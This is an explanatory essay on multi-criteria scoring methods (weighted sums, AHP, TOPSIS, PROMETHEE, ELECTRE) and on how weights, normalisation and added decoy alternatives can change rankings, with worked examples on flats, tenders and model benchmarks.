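# How weights and aggregation rules in multi-criteria scores can be gamed, and what this means for AI oversight

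## How many measurements become one ranking, and what the voting theorems say about it

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for comparing things that differ in several respects. Someone looking for a flat cares about floor area, rent and the walk to the station, and the largest flat is seldom the cheapest or the nearest. The methods combine such measurements into a single number, called a composite score, or a single ranking. Governments use them to narrow down policy options, and publishers use the same arithmetic to rank countries, universities, AI models and AI companies. Somebody has to decide what to measure, how to rescale it and how much each measurement counts. Any of these decisions can change what comes first, so a person with a stake in the result has several ways to influence it.

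### From a table to a score

Alternatives are the things being compared, and criteria are the dimensions on which they are measured. Publishers of indices usually call criteria "indicators". The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) advises British officials that analysts should first settle the objectives and criteria, then list the alternatives and fill in a table with a row for each alternative and a column for each criterion. Only then should they ask the decision-makers how much each criterion should count.

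The columns come in different units, so the next step is normalisation, which puts them on a common scale. Dong, Liu and colleagues, in *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, give the usual formula. Where more is better, the normalised value is

$$v = \frac{\text{raw value} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

and where less is better, as with rent, the numerator becomes the highest value minus the raw value. The best alternative on each criterion gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Many users multiply by 100.

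An aggregation rule then turns each row into one number. Write $v_j(x)$ for the score of alternative $x$ on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ for the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. Three common rules are the weighted sum, the weighted product and the minimum:

$$S(x)=\sum_j w_j v_j(x) \qquad P(x)=\prod_j v_j(x)^{w_j} \qquad M(x)=\min_j v_j(x)$$

Suppose a letting agent scores three flats from 0 to 100 on space and on location, using fixed standards, and weights the two equally.

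| Flat | Space | Location | Weighted sum | Weighted product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | **60** | 44.7 | 20 |
| B | 75 | 40 | 57.5 | **54.8** | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

Each rule has a different winner, and the order under the minimum rule is the exact reverse of the order under the weighted sum. The rules differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Under the weighted sum, a compensatory rule, ten extra points of space make up for ten missing points of location, however bad the location already is. Under the product, a weakness becomes harder to offset as it gets worse. Flat A, with 100 for space and 20 for location, would need about five more points of space to offset the loss of one point of location, and an alternative with a zero on any criterion scores zero overall. The minimum rule allows no compensation.

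The meaning of a weight depends on the aggregation rule. In a weighted sum, the weights set how many points gained on one criterion make up for a point lost on another. In a weighted product, they do the same for percentage changes, and the plain minimum doesn't use them at all. Podkopaev (2016), in *Interpreting Weights in Multiple Criteria Decision Making*, compared the weighted sum with three more elaborate methods on random data and found that differences in what the weights mean explain a significant part of the disagreement between the rankings. So even a person who honestly gives two methods the same weights may be asking for different trade-offs.

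### A weight is a rate of exchange

In a weighted sum, one more raw unit of a criterion (a dollar, a square metre) adds its weight divided by the range of its scale:

$$\frac{w_j}{\text{highest}_j - \text{lowest}_j}$$

So how much a dollar counts depends on both the weight and the range. If the range doubles and the weight stays the same, each dollar counts half as much.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, describes a car buyer who considers price very important and gives it a weight of 0.7, leaving 0.1 each for fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. Normalising each criterion to a scale of 0 to 10 stretches that $200 gap over the whole scale, just as it does the gap between 22 and 26 miles per gallon. The cheapest car then wins with 7.0 points, against 4.08 for the middle one and 3.0 for the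 most expensive (the article prints 0.3, evidently a slip), although the cheapest is worst or joint worst on everything except price. These weights imply that the buyer would pay only about $7 for an extra mile per gallon, which few people mean when they call price "very important".

We can't usefully say how important price is until someone has fixed the ends of the price scale. The weight on price should then reflect how much the step from the worst price to the best matters, compared with the step from the worst fuel economy to the best. Analysts call this swing weighting, and the British government requires it in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024). The document gives the example of a family choosing among cars that are all about equally safe. Safety matters a great deal to them, but it should get a low weight because it hardly separates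 the cars on offer.

People are bad at adjusting their weights to the range of each criterion. Monat collects experiments that measured this with an index from 0, for no adjustment, to 1, for the correct one. Two of the studies found averages of 0.34. In another, the index was 0.12 when participants simply rated importance, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they had to trade one criterion against another. Monat's remedy is to leave people's importance weights alone and use a "global" scale, which runs from the worst to the best value the decision-maker can imagine. A "local" scale runs only from the worst to the best alternative on the list. The global scale keeps a trivial gap between alternatives from filling the whole scale. But someone must still pick the end points, and that choice sets rates of exchange between the criteria, just as choosing weights does.

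Changing the scale alone can change which flat wins. The agent gave marks on a fixed scale, and flat A won. On a local scale, the marks for space become 100, 50 and 0, and those for location become 0, 66.7 and 100. With the same equal weights, flat B now wins with 58.3, and A ties with C at 50.

### What weights cannot do

One alternative dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. No set of positive weights can overturn dominance in a weighted sum. If $x$ dominates $y$, then

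$$S(x)-S(y)=\sum_j w_j\,[v_j(x)-v_j(y)]$$

contains no negative term and at least one positive term, so $x$ scores higher. (A zero weight on the one criterion where $x$ is better would produce a tie.) For this reason analysts look for dominated alternatives before they discuss weights at all.

The choice of weights can often decide which of the remaining options wins. On the agent's original marks, flat A comes first if space has more than 4/9 of the weight, flat C if it has less than 2/7, and flat B in between. A person who knows the marks can therefore pick the winner and then find weights that produce it, which is called strategic weighting. Small changes in the weights can be enough when the leaders are close. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives a worked example with four policy options, in which one option leads by 85 to 78.5 under weights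 of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent but loses by 82.5 to 83 under weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent.

Even an alternative that no other dominates may be unable to rank first under any weights. If flat B had 30 for location instead of 40, neither A nor C would dominate it, but no weights would put it first, because some weighted average of A's and C's scores would beat B's on both criteria. An alternative's ranking range runs from the best to the worst rank that any permitted weights can give it.

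### Arrow's theorem, with criteria as the voters

We can avoid arguing about units by discarding the numbers and keeping only the order of the alternatives on each criterion. Each criterion's ranking is then like a voter's ranked ballot, and one alternative beats another if it ranks higher on most criteria.

The trouble with this was known in the eighteenth century, when the Marquis de Condorcet described it for elections. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a case in HELM, a public suite of tests for language models. These are the results of three older models on questions in formal logic, where a shorter time and a shorter output count as better:

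| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time, seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length, bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each winner leads on two of the three criteria, so majority rule produces a cycle and gives no ranking.

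The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), asked whether some cleverer rule would do better. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five conditions. With criteria in the place of voters they read:

- The rule works for every possible combination of orders on the criteria.
- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
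- If one alternative is ahead of another on every criterion, it is ahead in the result.
- No single criterion is a dictator, settling every pair on which it separates the alternatives, whatever the other criteria show.
- The order of two alternatives in the result depends only on how those two compare on each criterion. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives no rule meets all five.

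The argument is short for two criteria, say cost and safety. Suppose $x$ is ahead of $y$ on cost and behind on safety, and the rule ranks $x$ above $y$. By independence, it must do so whenever the two compare this way. Now suppose the order on cost is $x, y, z$ and the order on safety is $y, z, x$. The rule ranks $x$ above $y$, and it ranks $y$ above $z$ because $y$ is ahead on both criteria. So it must rank $x$ above $z$, even though $x$ is ahead of $z$ only on cost. Cost therefore overrides safety for a second pair, and repeating the step with other orders extends this to all pairs, which makes cost a dictator. The rule can avoid a dictator only by declaring a tie whenever cost and safety conflict. In that case, suppose the order on cost is $x, y, z$ and the order on safety is $z, x, y$. Then $x$ ties with $z$ and $z$ ties with $y$, so $x$ and $y$ should tie. But $x$ must rank above $y$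 because it is ahead on both criteria, so no ranking meets all the conditions.

The proof relies most heavily on independence, which is also the condition that people dispute most. Arrow defended it with an example in which three voters rank four candidates, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two voters have the order $x, y, z, w$ and the third has $z, w, x, y$. Candidate $x$ wins with 10 points against 8 for $z$. If $y$ is removed, $x$ and $z$ tie, even though every voter places $y$ below $x$. When two alternatives swap places completely after a third enters or leaves, the result is called a rank reversal. Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition is about voters changing their minds over a fixed list of candidates, not about changes to the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long dispute over whether Arrow confused the two, and both matter to anyone running a ranking.

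The economist Eric Maskin (2024) argues in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that the condition is too strict and that a suitably modified version removes the impossibility. His view has some merit, because the number of other alternatives between $x$ and $z$ on a criterion may roughly indicate how far apart they are. However, anyone can change that number by adding more alternatives.

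### How much of this applies to scores

Arrow's theorem allows for tables of results that produce no circle, and Arrow noted that the paradox "need not occur". A well-known safe case is a single-peaked one, where the alternatives can be placed in a line so that each criterion has one best point and results get steadily worse on either side of it. Gordienko and colleagues looked for this pattern in HELM's 57 exam subjects and found it in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria they tried. When they searched sets of three criteria for circles, they found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. These findings are compatible because a given set of criteria often produces no circle, but someone free to choose the set can usually find one that does.

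The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a different objection, for moral criteria. A voter can change their mind about a given alternative, but a criterion always gives the same result for it, so there is no reason to demand a rule that handles every conceivable order. This is persuasive for a single decision where the scores are already known, but less so when a publisher fixes the rule before the alternatives arrive, as in any ranking open to new entrants.

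The larger limit is that Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use orders. A weighted sum also uses the sizes of the gaps, and on fixed scales it can meet the theorem's other conditions. It always yields a ranking, it respects dominance, and the order of two flats depends only on their own marks. On local scales that last property fails, since a third flat can move the ends of the scale. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if each voter's utilities are measured on a proper scale, as long as nobody can compare one voter's units with another's. For criteria, the missing comparison is the rate of exchange, such as how many dollars a mile per gallon is worth. Composite scores therefore escape Arrow's theorem through their units and weights, which the publisher has to choose and justify without help from the theorem.

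### When the inputs come from people with interests

Arrow took the ballots as given. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently asked whether voters have reason to fill them in honestly. Their theorem also requires less of the rule, which need only pick one winner, not produce a whole ranking (Demuynck 2026, *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*). Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the result for rules that involve no chance, pick a single winner from three or more alternatives, and accept every possible ranking from the voters. Under any such rule, either one fixed voter always gets their favourite, or some alternative can never win, or a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

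A judge can game a points count by ranking a strong rival last. For example, three judges rank four entries, giving 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last. Two judges put Q first and P second, and the third puts P first and Q second, so Q beats P by 11 points to 10. If the third judge moves Q to last place, Q drops to 9 and P wins. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the method in the eighteenth century, is said to have answered this objection by saying that the method was meant for honest people.

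Judges can still manipulate the outcome when they give marks instead of rankings. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the theorem about rankings from a broader one about "game forms", which are procedures in which the participants' moves determine the outcome. Apart from trivial cases, no such procedure can guarantee every participant a move that is best whatever the others do. With marks, a judge can even cheat without misstating their order of preference. Suppose the first judge honestly gives P 8 and Q 7, and two others each give P 6 and Q 7. Q wins by 21 to 20. If the first judge cuts Q's mark to 5, P wins by 20 to 19, though that judge has still truthfully marked P above Q.

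The theorem proves that such openings exist, but not how often they arise or how hard they are to find. According to Conitzer and Walsh, a voter who knows the other ballots can quickly find a successful false ranking under Borda's count, if there is one, while for some other rules the general problem is computationally hard. The theorem matters when someone with an interest in the result supplies the entry for a criterion, such as a judge on a panel or a company reporting its own figures. It does not apply to a criterion as such, since a thermometer reading, for example, is not chosen to favour a result.

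### Four ways to game a result

People can interfere at four separate points, usually controlled by different people. Each change below alters which of the three flats wins. The starting point is the weighted sum with equal weights, which gives A 60, B 57.5 and C 50. The exception is the second row, where the agent uses local scales and B starts ahead with 58.3.

| What changes | Who can usually change it | Example | Result |
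|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The designer of the score | Space counts for 40 per cent instead of 50 | B 54, A 52, C 50 |
| The alternatives | Whoever decides what goes on the list | The agent adds a flat with 50 for space and 0 for location | A 70, B 65, C 50 |
| A judge's grades | The judge | A friend of B's landlord marks A's location 10 instead of 20 | B 57.5, A 55, C 50 |
| The measured inputs | The party under assessment | B's landlord counts the balcony as floor area, and space rises from 75 to 85 | B 62.5, A 60, C 50 |

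The last row shows indicator gaming, in which the measured value goes up but the flat stays the same. All three other flats dominate the one added in the second row, so nobody would rent it instead of them.

Dominance protects only against the first of these. A designer who changes the weights cannot lift an alternative above one that dominates it, but a judge or a landlord can, because they change the table. Independence of irrelevant alternatives would block the second, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem bears on the third and fourth. Neither theorem addresses the designer, who doesn't need to misreport anything. Equal weights and a 40/60 split are both defensible for a flat, and the designer can look at the marks before choosing.

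## Rank reversal, 1983 to 2026

The letting agent added a flat that nobody would rent, and this changed which flat ranked first. Decision analysts have argued about this effect, called rank reversal, since 1983. For most of that time they argued about one method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Among 130 journal articles on rank reversal from 1980 to 2015, 99 dealt with AHP.

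### Scores from comparisons

AHP is meant for people who can't put a number on how good a flat's location is, but can say which of two flats has the better location and roughly by how much. For each criterion, the judge compares the alternatives two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally good) to 9 (extremely better). The judge's answer $a_{ij}$ is how many times better $i$ is than $j$. If the judge is perfectly consistent, $a_{ij}=a_{ik}\,a_{kj}$, and each answer is the ratio of two numbers, one for each alternative. AHP calls these numbers priorities and scales them to add up to one within each criterion. If A's location is three times as good as B's and B's is twice as good as C's, the priorities are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

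Real judges contradict themselves, so Saaty's method takes the principal eigenvector of the table of answers. This gives the exact priorities when the answers are consistent and a compromise when they are not. The method also divides the inconsistency of the answers by that of randomly filled tables, and analysts customarily accept a ratio below 10 per cent.

The judge compares the criteria in the same way to get their weights, and the final score is a weighted sum. If $s_j(x)$ is the score of $x$ on criterion $j$ before scaling, then

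$$S(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{s_j(x)}{\sum_y s_j(y)}$$

The denominator is a total over every alternative on the list, so anyone who adds an alternative changes it.

### An exact copy changes the winner

*On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) contains the first published example of rank reversal, using scores derived from pairwise comparisons. *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) contains a similar example, with arithmetic that is easier to follow because the scores are assigned directly on a scale from 1 to 10. This second example has three equally weighted criteria.

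| Alternative | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | **0.37** |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | **0.47** | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| D, a copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Without D, the columns add up to 11, 11 and 18. The scores of the two leaders are

$$A=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac{1}{11}+\tfrac{9}{11}+\tfrac{8}{18}\right)=0.45 \qquad B=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac{9}{11}+\tfrac{1}{11}+\tfrac{9}{18}\right)=0.47$$

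With D, the totals become 20, 12 and 27:

$$A=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{9}{12}+\tfrac{8}{27}\right)=0.37 \qquad B=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac{9}{20}+\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{9}{27}\right)=0.29$$

At first, B's eight-point lead on criterion 1 cancels A's eight-point lead on criterion 2, and B wins on criterion 3. Adding the copy of B nearly doubles the total of the first column, to 20, but raises the second by only one point, to 12. A point on criterion 2 is now worth 20/12, or 1.67, times as much as a point on criterion 1, although the weights have not changed. A's lead on criterion 2 therefore outweighs B's lead on criterion 1.

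### Fault or feature

Belton and Gear blamed the normalisation. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, went further and called the method's rankings "arbitrary". He traced the problem to the principle that a judge can set the weights of the criteria without reference to the alternatives. When the scores in each column add up to one, a weight of one third on criterion 1 represents the combined worth of all the listed alternatives' performance on that criterion. A judge who says "a third" without seeing the list can't have meant that, and the meaning of the weight changes when the list grows. On this view, a person who prefers B to A has no reason to change their mind on hearing that a second B exists.

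Saaty thought there could be a very good reason for a ranking to reverse. *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* borrows a story about a woman who finds two hats in the only hat shop in town. When the assistant brings out a second copy of one of them, she may well choose the other, to avoid meeting someone in the same hat. The paper also takes an example from Forman, a fellow defender of AHP. Susan is better than Jack at everything except computing, which the company badly needs, so the company values Jack more. It then hires John, who can also use computers, though not as well as Jack, and Susan becomes the more valued of the two. Saaty argues that if one such hire isn't enough to change the order, some number of them must be. A method that scores people one at a time can't take that number into account. Saaty also doubts that judges have fixed standards to score against,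 since someone who has eaten in few restaurants may revise their idea of a good one after visiting another.

Both stories describe convincingly how people choose, but they don't support the disputed arithmetic equally well. In Saaty's worked version of the hat story, style has a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. When a copy of the first hat appears, that hat's score falls from 0.60 to about 0.25, and the other hat's rises from 0.40 to about 0.50. But Saaty also enters new judgements for rareness, on which the two hats were equal before the copy arrived and the unique hat is six times as good afterwards. Any method would respond to that change. If we divide by the best score in each column instead of by the total, the first hat leads by 1.00 to 0.73 before the copy arrives and trails by 0.50 to 0.73 afterwards. So the woman's change of mind doesn't depend on dividing by the total, which is the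 step Belton and Gear attacked.

Forman's example is harder to dismiss, because nobody revises a judgement about Jack or Susan. Whether the new order is right depends on the purpose of the ranking. John's arrival matters if the company wants to know whose departure would hurt it most, but not if it is awarding a prize for the year's best work. AHP's original scaling takes the first approach on every criterion, even ones such as a flat's floor area, where the existence of other large flats makes no difference to the tenant.

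Saaty's marketing examples are a bigger problem for AHP. He reports that shoppers who prefer a $150 product to a $300 one often switch to the $300 product once the seller puts a similar one beside it at $1,000. He then works through an AHP case in which product A is of much better quality than B but costs three times as much, and A leads by 0.54 to 0.46. Adding a third product with A's quality and a still higher price puts B ahead by 0.38 to 0.34. The added product therefore hurts the one it resembles, whereas in the shop it helps. AHP can't explain the shoppers' behaviour because its scaling reduces the influence of whatever criteria the added product scores well on.

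*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes an intermediate position, arguing that reversal does not in itself invalidate the method but obliges its users to identify the situations that suit it. More recently, Kazibudzki (2022) defends the method in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, arguing that priorities only estimate what a judge thinks, so examples that treat them as exact prove nothing. That is a fair caution about a lead of 0.47 to 0.45, but it doesn't address Ishizaka and Siraj's version, where the order still changes even though the scores contain no comparisons to misjudge.

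### What the repairs leave unrepaired

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on the same criterion. AHP users now call this the ideal mode and the original scaling the distributive mode. In the example, the best score on each of the three criteria is 9, which gives B 0.70 and A 0.67. Adding a copy of B doesn't change these best scores, so B stays ahead.

Saaty and Vargas replied in 1984 with an example in which a newcomer matched an existing alternative on two criteria and set a new maximum on the third, and the order changed again. The order also changes here if criterion 1 has no ceiling and a newcomer scores 12 on it and 1 on each of the others. A then leads B by 0.66 to 0.62, and the newcomer gets 0.41.

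Belton and Gear answered in 1985 that the weights should change along with the list. Under the original scaling, if each weight grows in proportion to its column total and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one, adding the copy of B leaves B ahead of A by 0.32 to 0.31. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley, 2004) also repairs the method by linking the weights to the normalisation. But a publisher must then announce new weights whenever anyone joins or leaves the list, and Ishizaka and Siraj point out that this gives up AHP's idea of setting weights independently of the alternatives.

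In 1993 Lootsma proposed the multiplicative AHP, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. Dividing a column by any number then changes every alternative's product by the same factor, so their order stays the same. In the example, A's product is 72 and B's is 81, whatever other alternatives are on the list.

The drawback of multiplying scores is that it implies a different view of what is good than adding them does. Ishizaka and Siraj imagine someone who likes apples and pears equally. Multiplication ranks five apples and four pears (20) above fifteen apples and one pear (15), although the second bag holds 16 pieces of fruit and the first only nine. Saaty and Vargas also objected that 0.5 raised to the power 0.3 is larger than 0.5 raised to the power 0.7, so a score seems to count for more under the smaller weight. This objection is weak because a heavier weight is supposed to make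 a poor score lower the result more, and only comparisons between alternatives affect the ranking.

Multiplication doesn't prevent the rank reversals that contradictory judgements cause either. Ishizaka and Siraj give a table comparing five alternatives on a single criterion, with a consistency ratio of 0.07, which is within the customary limit. The judge has said that b is twice as good as a, but also that a is four times as good as e and that b and e are equal. The last two judgements imply that a is four times as good as b. The method puts a ahead of b, by 0.341 to 0.313. Without e, b leads by 0.421 to 0.344. The geometric mean, which the multiplicative version uses to turn comparisons into scores, swaps the two in the same way. Their remedy is software that warns the judge about a contradictory answer as soon as it is entered.

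**Fixed reference scales.** The last repair is to fix the ends of each scale before anyone knows what will be on the list, so that no newcomer can move them. Monat's "global" scale is an example. Kazibudzki cites a result by Barzilai and Golany that no normalisation can prevent rank reversal, but this can only apply to normalisations calculated from the list. In a weighted sum, even a newcomer that goes beyond the fixed ends leaves the order of the existing options unchanged, so long as the publisher lets it score above 1 and doesn't stretch the scale to fit. Someone still has to choose the end points, with less information than the list would have given them.

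Saaty called this repair, scoring against standards, "absolute measurement." He agreed that it preserves rank but thought it suited only judges with enough experience to have standards. Ishizaka and Siraj report that later AHP writers advise using the distributive mode when the list is closed or when analysts want the alternatives to affect one another. They advise the ideal mode when the list is open, as in a ranking that new entrants can join, and analysts don't want the alternatives to affect one another. But the two modes can produce different winners, so anyone who picks the mode after seeing the scores has one more way to choose the result.

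### The same effect in an ordinary weighted sum

None of this requires pairwise comparisons. Min-max scaling, the usual normalisation in published indices, takes its end points from the list. Here are three alternatives with equal weights, before and after a fourth one arrives:

| Alternative | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 0.60 | **0.55** |
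| B | 6 | 7 | **0.625** | 0.375 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 12 | – | 0.50 |

Criterion 2 originally runs from 2 to 7, so each point is a fifth of the scale. Adding D, which ranks second, raises the top of the range to 12, so each point becomes a tenth. B loses 0.25 because its strength is criterion 2, while A loses 0.05.

D doesn't need to be that extreme. If D has a 5 on the first criterion, any value above 7⅓ on the second puts A ahead of B. D's score stays at 0.50 however high the second value is, and A's score is always above 0.50, so someone who wants A to win can add D without any risk that D will win.

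### TOPSIS

Another widely used method ranks alternatives by distance. Hwang and Yoon published the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, or TOPSIS, in 1981. It works as follows:

1. Normalise each column. The original version divides by the square root of the sum of squares, and a common simpler one divides by the largest value.
2. Multiply each column by its weight.
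3. Put together an imaginary ideal alternative from the best value in each column, and a "negative ideal" from the worst.
4. Measure each alternative's straight-line distance to the ideal, $S^+$, and to the negative ideal, $S^-$.
5. Calculate the closeness $C = S^-/(S^+ + S^-)$, which runs from 0 to 1, and rank by it.

Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026), in *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, apply the simpler version to four fighter aircraft, with equal weights:

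| Aircraft | Speed | Ferry range | Payload | $S^+$ | $S^-$ | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1,500 | 20,000 | 0.490 | 0.124 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2,700 | 18,000 | 0.143 | 0.525 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2,000 | 21,000 | 0.382 | 0.234 | 0.380 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1,800 | 20,000 | 0.358 | 0.217 | 0.378 |

They then add a fifth aircraft with a speed of 2.0 and a payload of 21,000. A range of 2,700 matches the existing best, so the ideal and the order of the other four don't change. If we raise the range to 3,240, aircraft 4 passes aircraft 3 by 0.310 to 0.307, because aircraft 3's advantage in range shrinks from 0.074 of the scale to 0.062 while aircraft 4's advantage in speed stays the same. The new aircraft now ranks first, so the winner has changed for a good reason, and the reversal is lower in the ranking.

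Shih and colleagues leave out pairs in which one alternative dominates the other, since adding an alternative can't reverse their order. For other pairs, they suppose that $p$ ranks above $q$ and that an added alternative sets a new best value on one criterion. They find that $p$ stays above $q$ if $q$ is at least as good as $p$ on that criterion. The order can reverse only if $p$ is better there, because $p$'s lead then depends partly on a criterion that now counts for less. Even then, they expect a reversal only when the two are nearly tied.

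The second condition is less reliable than the first. It rests on an argument that some terms in the formula are much larger than others, and it fails in some other versions of TOPSIS. With min-max scaling, aircraft 2 starts well ahead of aircraft 4, by 0.586 to 0.497, yet adding an aircraft with 2.6 times the longest existing range puts aircraft 4 in front. If we measure distance by adding up the gaps on each criterion instead of in a straight line, twice the longest range is enough to reverse the order. (TOPSIS is then equivalent to the equally weighted sum.) Counting only the largest gap keeps aircraft 2 ahead whatever the added aircraft's range, but it gives aircraft 2 and 3 the same score because it ignores most of the table.

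Most proposed repairs change the normalisation or fix the two ideal points. Shih and colleagues recommend fixing the points, but write in one place that this prevents reversal completely and in another that it reduces the likelihood. Fixing the points does prevent reversal if the analyst sets them in the original units, such as a range of 5,000, because each aircraft's closeness then does not depend on the other aircraft. But Shih and colleagues propose adding an imaginary reference aircraft with the maximum values and dividing by the largest value in the column, which works only until a real aircraft beats the imaginary one. Two newer methods, SPOTIS and COMET, avoid reversals by construction. According to Shih and colleagues, the results of SPOTIS may depend heavily on the reference points its user picks, and COMET needs experts to build a set of rules that grows quickly with the number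 of criteria.

### ELECTRE and PROMETHEE

Two families of methods, popular in Europe, avoid a common scale and compare alternatives in pairs. In PROMETHEE II, $\pi(a,x)$ is the share of the total weight on which $a$ beats $x$, with partial credit for small margins if the user wants it. The ranking follows the "net flow", which is the average of an alternative's wins minus its losses against the other $n-1$:

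$$\phi(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{x\neq a}\big[\pi(a,x)-\pi(x,a)\big]$$

A third alternative contributes one term to $a$'s total and a different term to $b$'s, so it can change their order without affecting their direct comparison. Without partial credit, this is a weighted version of the points count in Arrow's example. Each term lies between −1 and 1, so one arrival or departure moves the gap between two totals by at most 2 and cannot reverse a lead of more than $2/(n-1)$ in net flow. With eleven alternatives, that limit is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Mareschal, De Smet and Nemery De Bellevaux (2008) derived conditions under which the method can reverse a ranking, and Dejaegere and De Smet (2022), in *A new threshold for the detection of possible rank reversal occurrences*, offer a stricter threshold. Such limits reassure a publisher about a single new entrant, but someone who can enter five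 alternatives can move the gap by up to 10.

In ELECTRE, $a$ "outranks" $b$ if criteria with enough weight support $a$ and $a$ is not far worse than $b$ on any criterion. These comparisons can form cycles or leave pairs undecided, so the versions that produce a ranking need a further procedure that uses the whole list of alternatives. Adding an alternative can therefore change the order of the others. In 2008, Wang and Triantaphyllou tested two versions on ten published real cases. In six, the top-ranked alternative changed after they replaced a lower-ranked one with something worse. Figueira and Roy replied that this is a limit of the method but doesn't invalidate it.

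### How often it happens

Early estimates of how often rankings reverse came from simulations with random numbers. In 1998, Zanakis and colleagues simulated eight methods and found no reversals in the weighted sum or the weighted product, some in TOPSIS, more in AHP and the most in ELECTRE. Reversals were more common when there were more alternatives. Buede and Maxwell had found in 1995 that AHP did better than TOPSIS and seldom departed from a fixed-scale benchmark. The 1998 simulation did not use scores that depend on the other alternatives, so the absence of reversals in the weighted sum is weak evidence about practice.

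Public purchasing provides real data. Many governments award contracts by a weighted sum of quality and price, and score each price relative to the lowest bid. Suppose price and quality carry 50 points each, and a bid gets 50 × (lowest price ÷ own price) for price:

| Bid | Price | Quality points | Total without R | Total with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 30 | **80** | 60 |
| Q | 125 | 38 | 78 | **62** |
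| R | 60 | 5 | – | 55 |

R loses, but it cuts P's lead on price from ten points to six, so Q wins the contract with its eight-point lead on quality.

Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, collected 303 Dutch tenders and looked for such bids. For 211 that used relative scoring, they calculated whether adding a losing bid could have changed the winner. This was possible in 19 per cent of the tenders without a minimum quality standard and 8 per cent of those with one. In 75 of the 211, the winner had both the best price and the best quality, which rules out a reversal. About one in five of the remaining 136 were vulnerable. Tenders with four or more bids were vulnerable more often (17.5 per cent) than those with two or three (10.5 per cent).

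Removing the cheapest losing bid changed the winner much less often than adding a bid did, in about one tender in 40. *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) compared 38 scoring formulas, and Schotanus and colleagues quote removal rates from it of between about 1 and 6 per cent for the common relative formulas. The removal rate is the better guide to accidental reversals because it measures how often a bid that someone really made decided the contract. The addition rate measures how often any bid could have done so, and therefore the opportunity for someone who wants a particular result. The invented bids used to calculate it were on average 42 per cent cheaper than the cheapest real one.

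Governments disagree about relative scoring. Schotanus and colleagues report that Portugal bans it in public tenders, while South Africa requires it for price when a contract depends on several criteria. The Dutch purchasing office that supplied most of their data has almost stopped using it. The law firm SHMA's *Evaluating price in tenders* (2025) reports that British government guidance now discourages it unless the buyer can justify it, and recommends dividing quality by cost. Each bid's ratio depends only on that bid, so in the example the method favours Q with or without R.

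### Decoys

An honest supplier with a cheap, poor product can unknowingly cause a rank reversal that decides a contract between two others. Theorists have also shown how to design a decoy, an alternative entered to change the order of the others. Roland, De Smet and Verly (2012) treated rank reversal as a way to manipulate PROMETHEE II, and Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet (2023) developed a way to identify third alternatives that would reverse the order of a chosen pair. As a safeguard, De Smet proposes ranking many different samples of the alternatives and counting how often each alternative ranks above each of the others.

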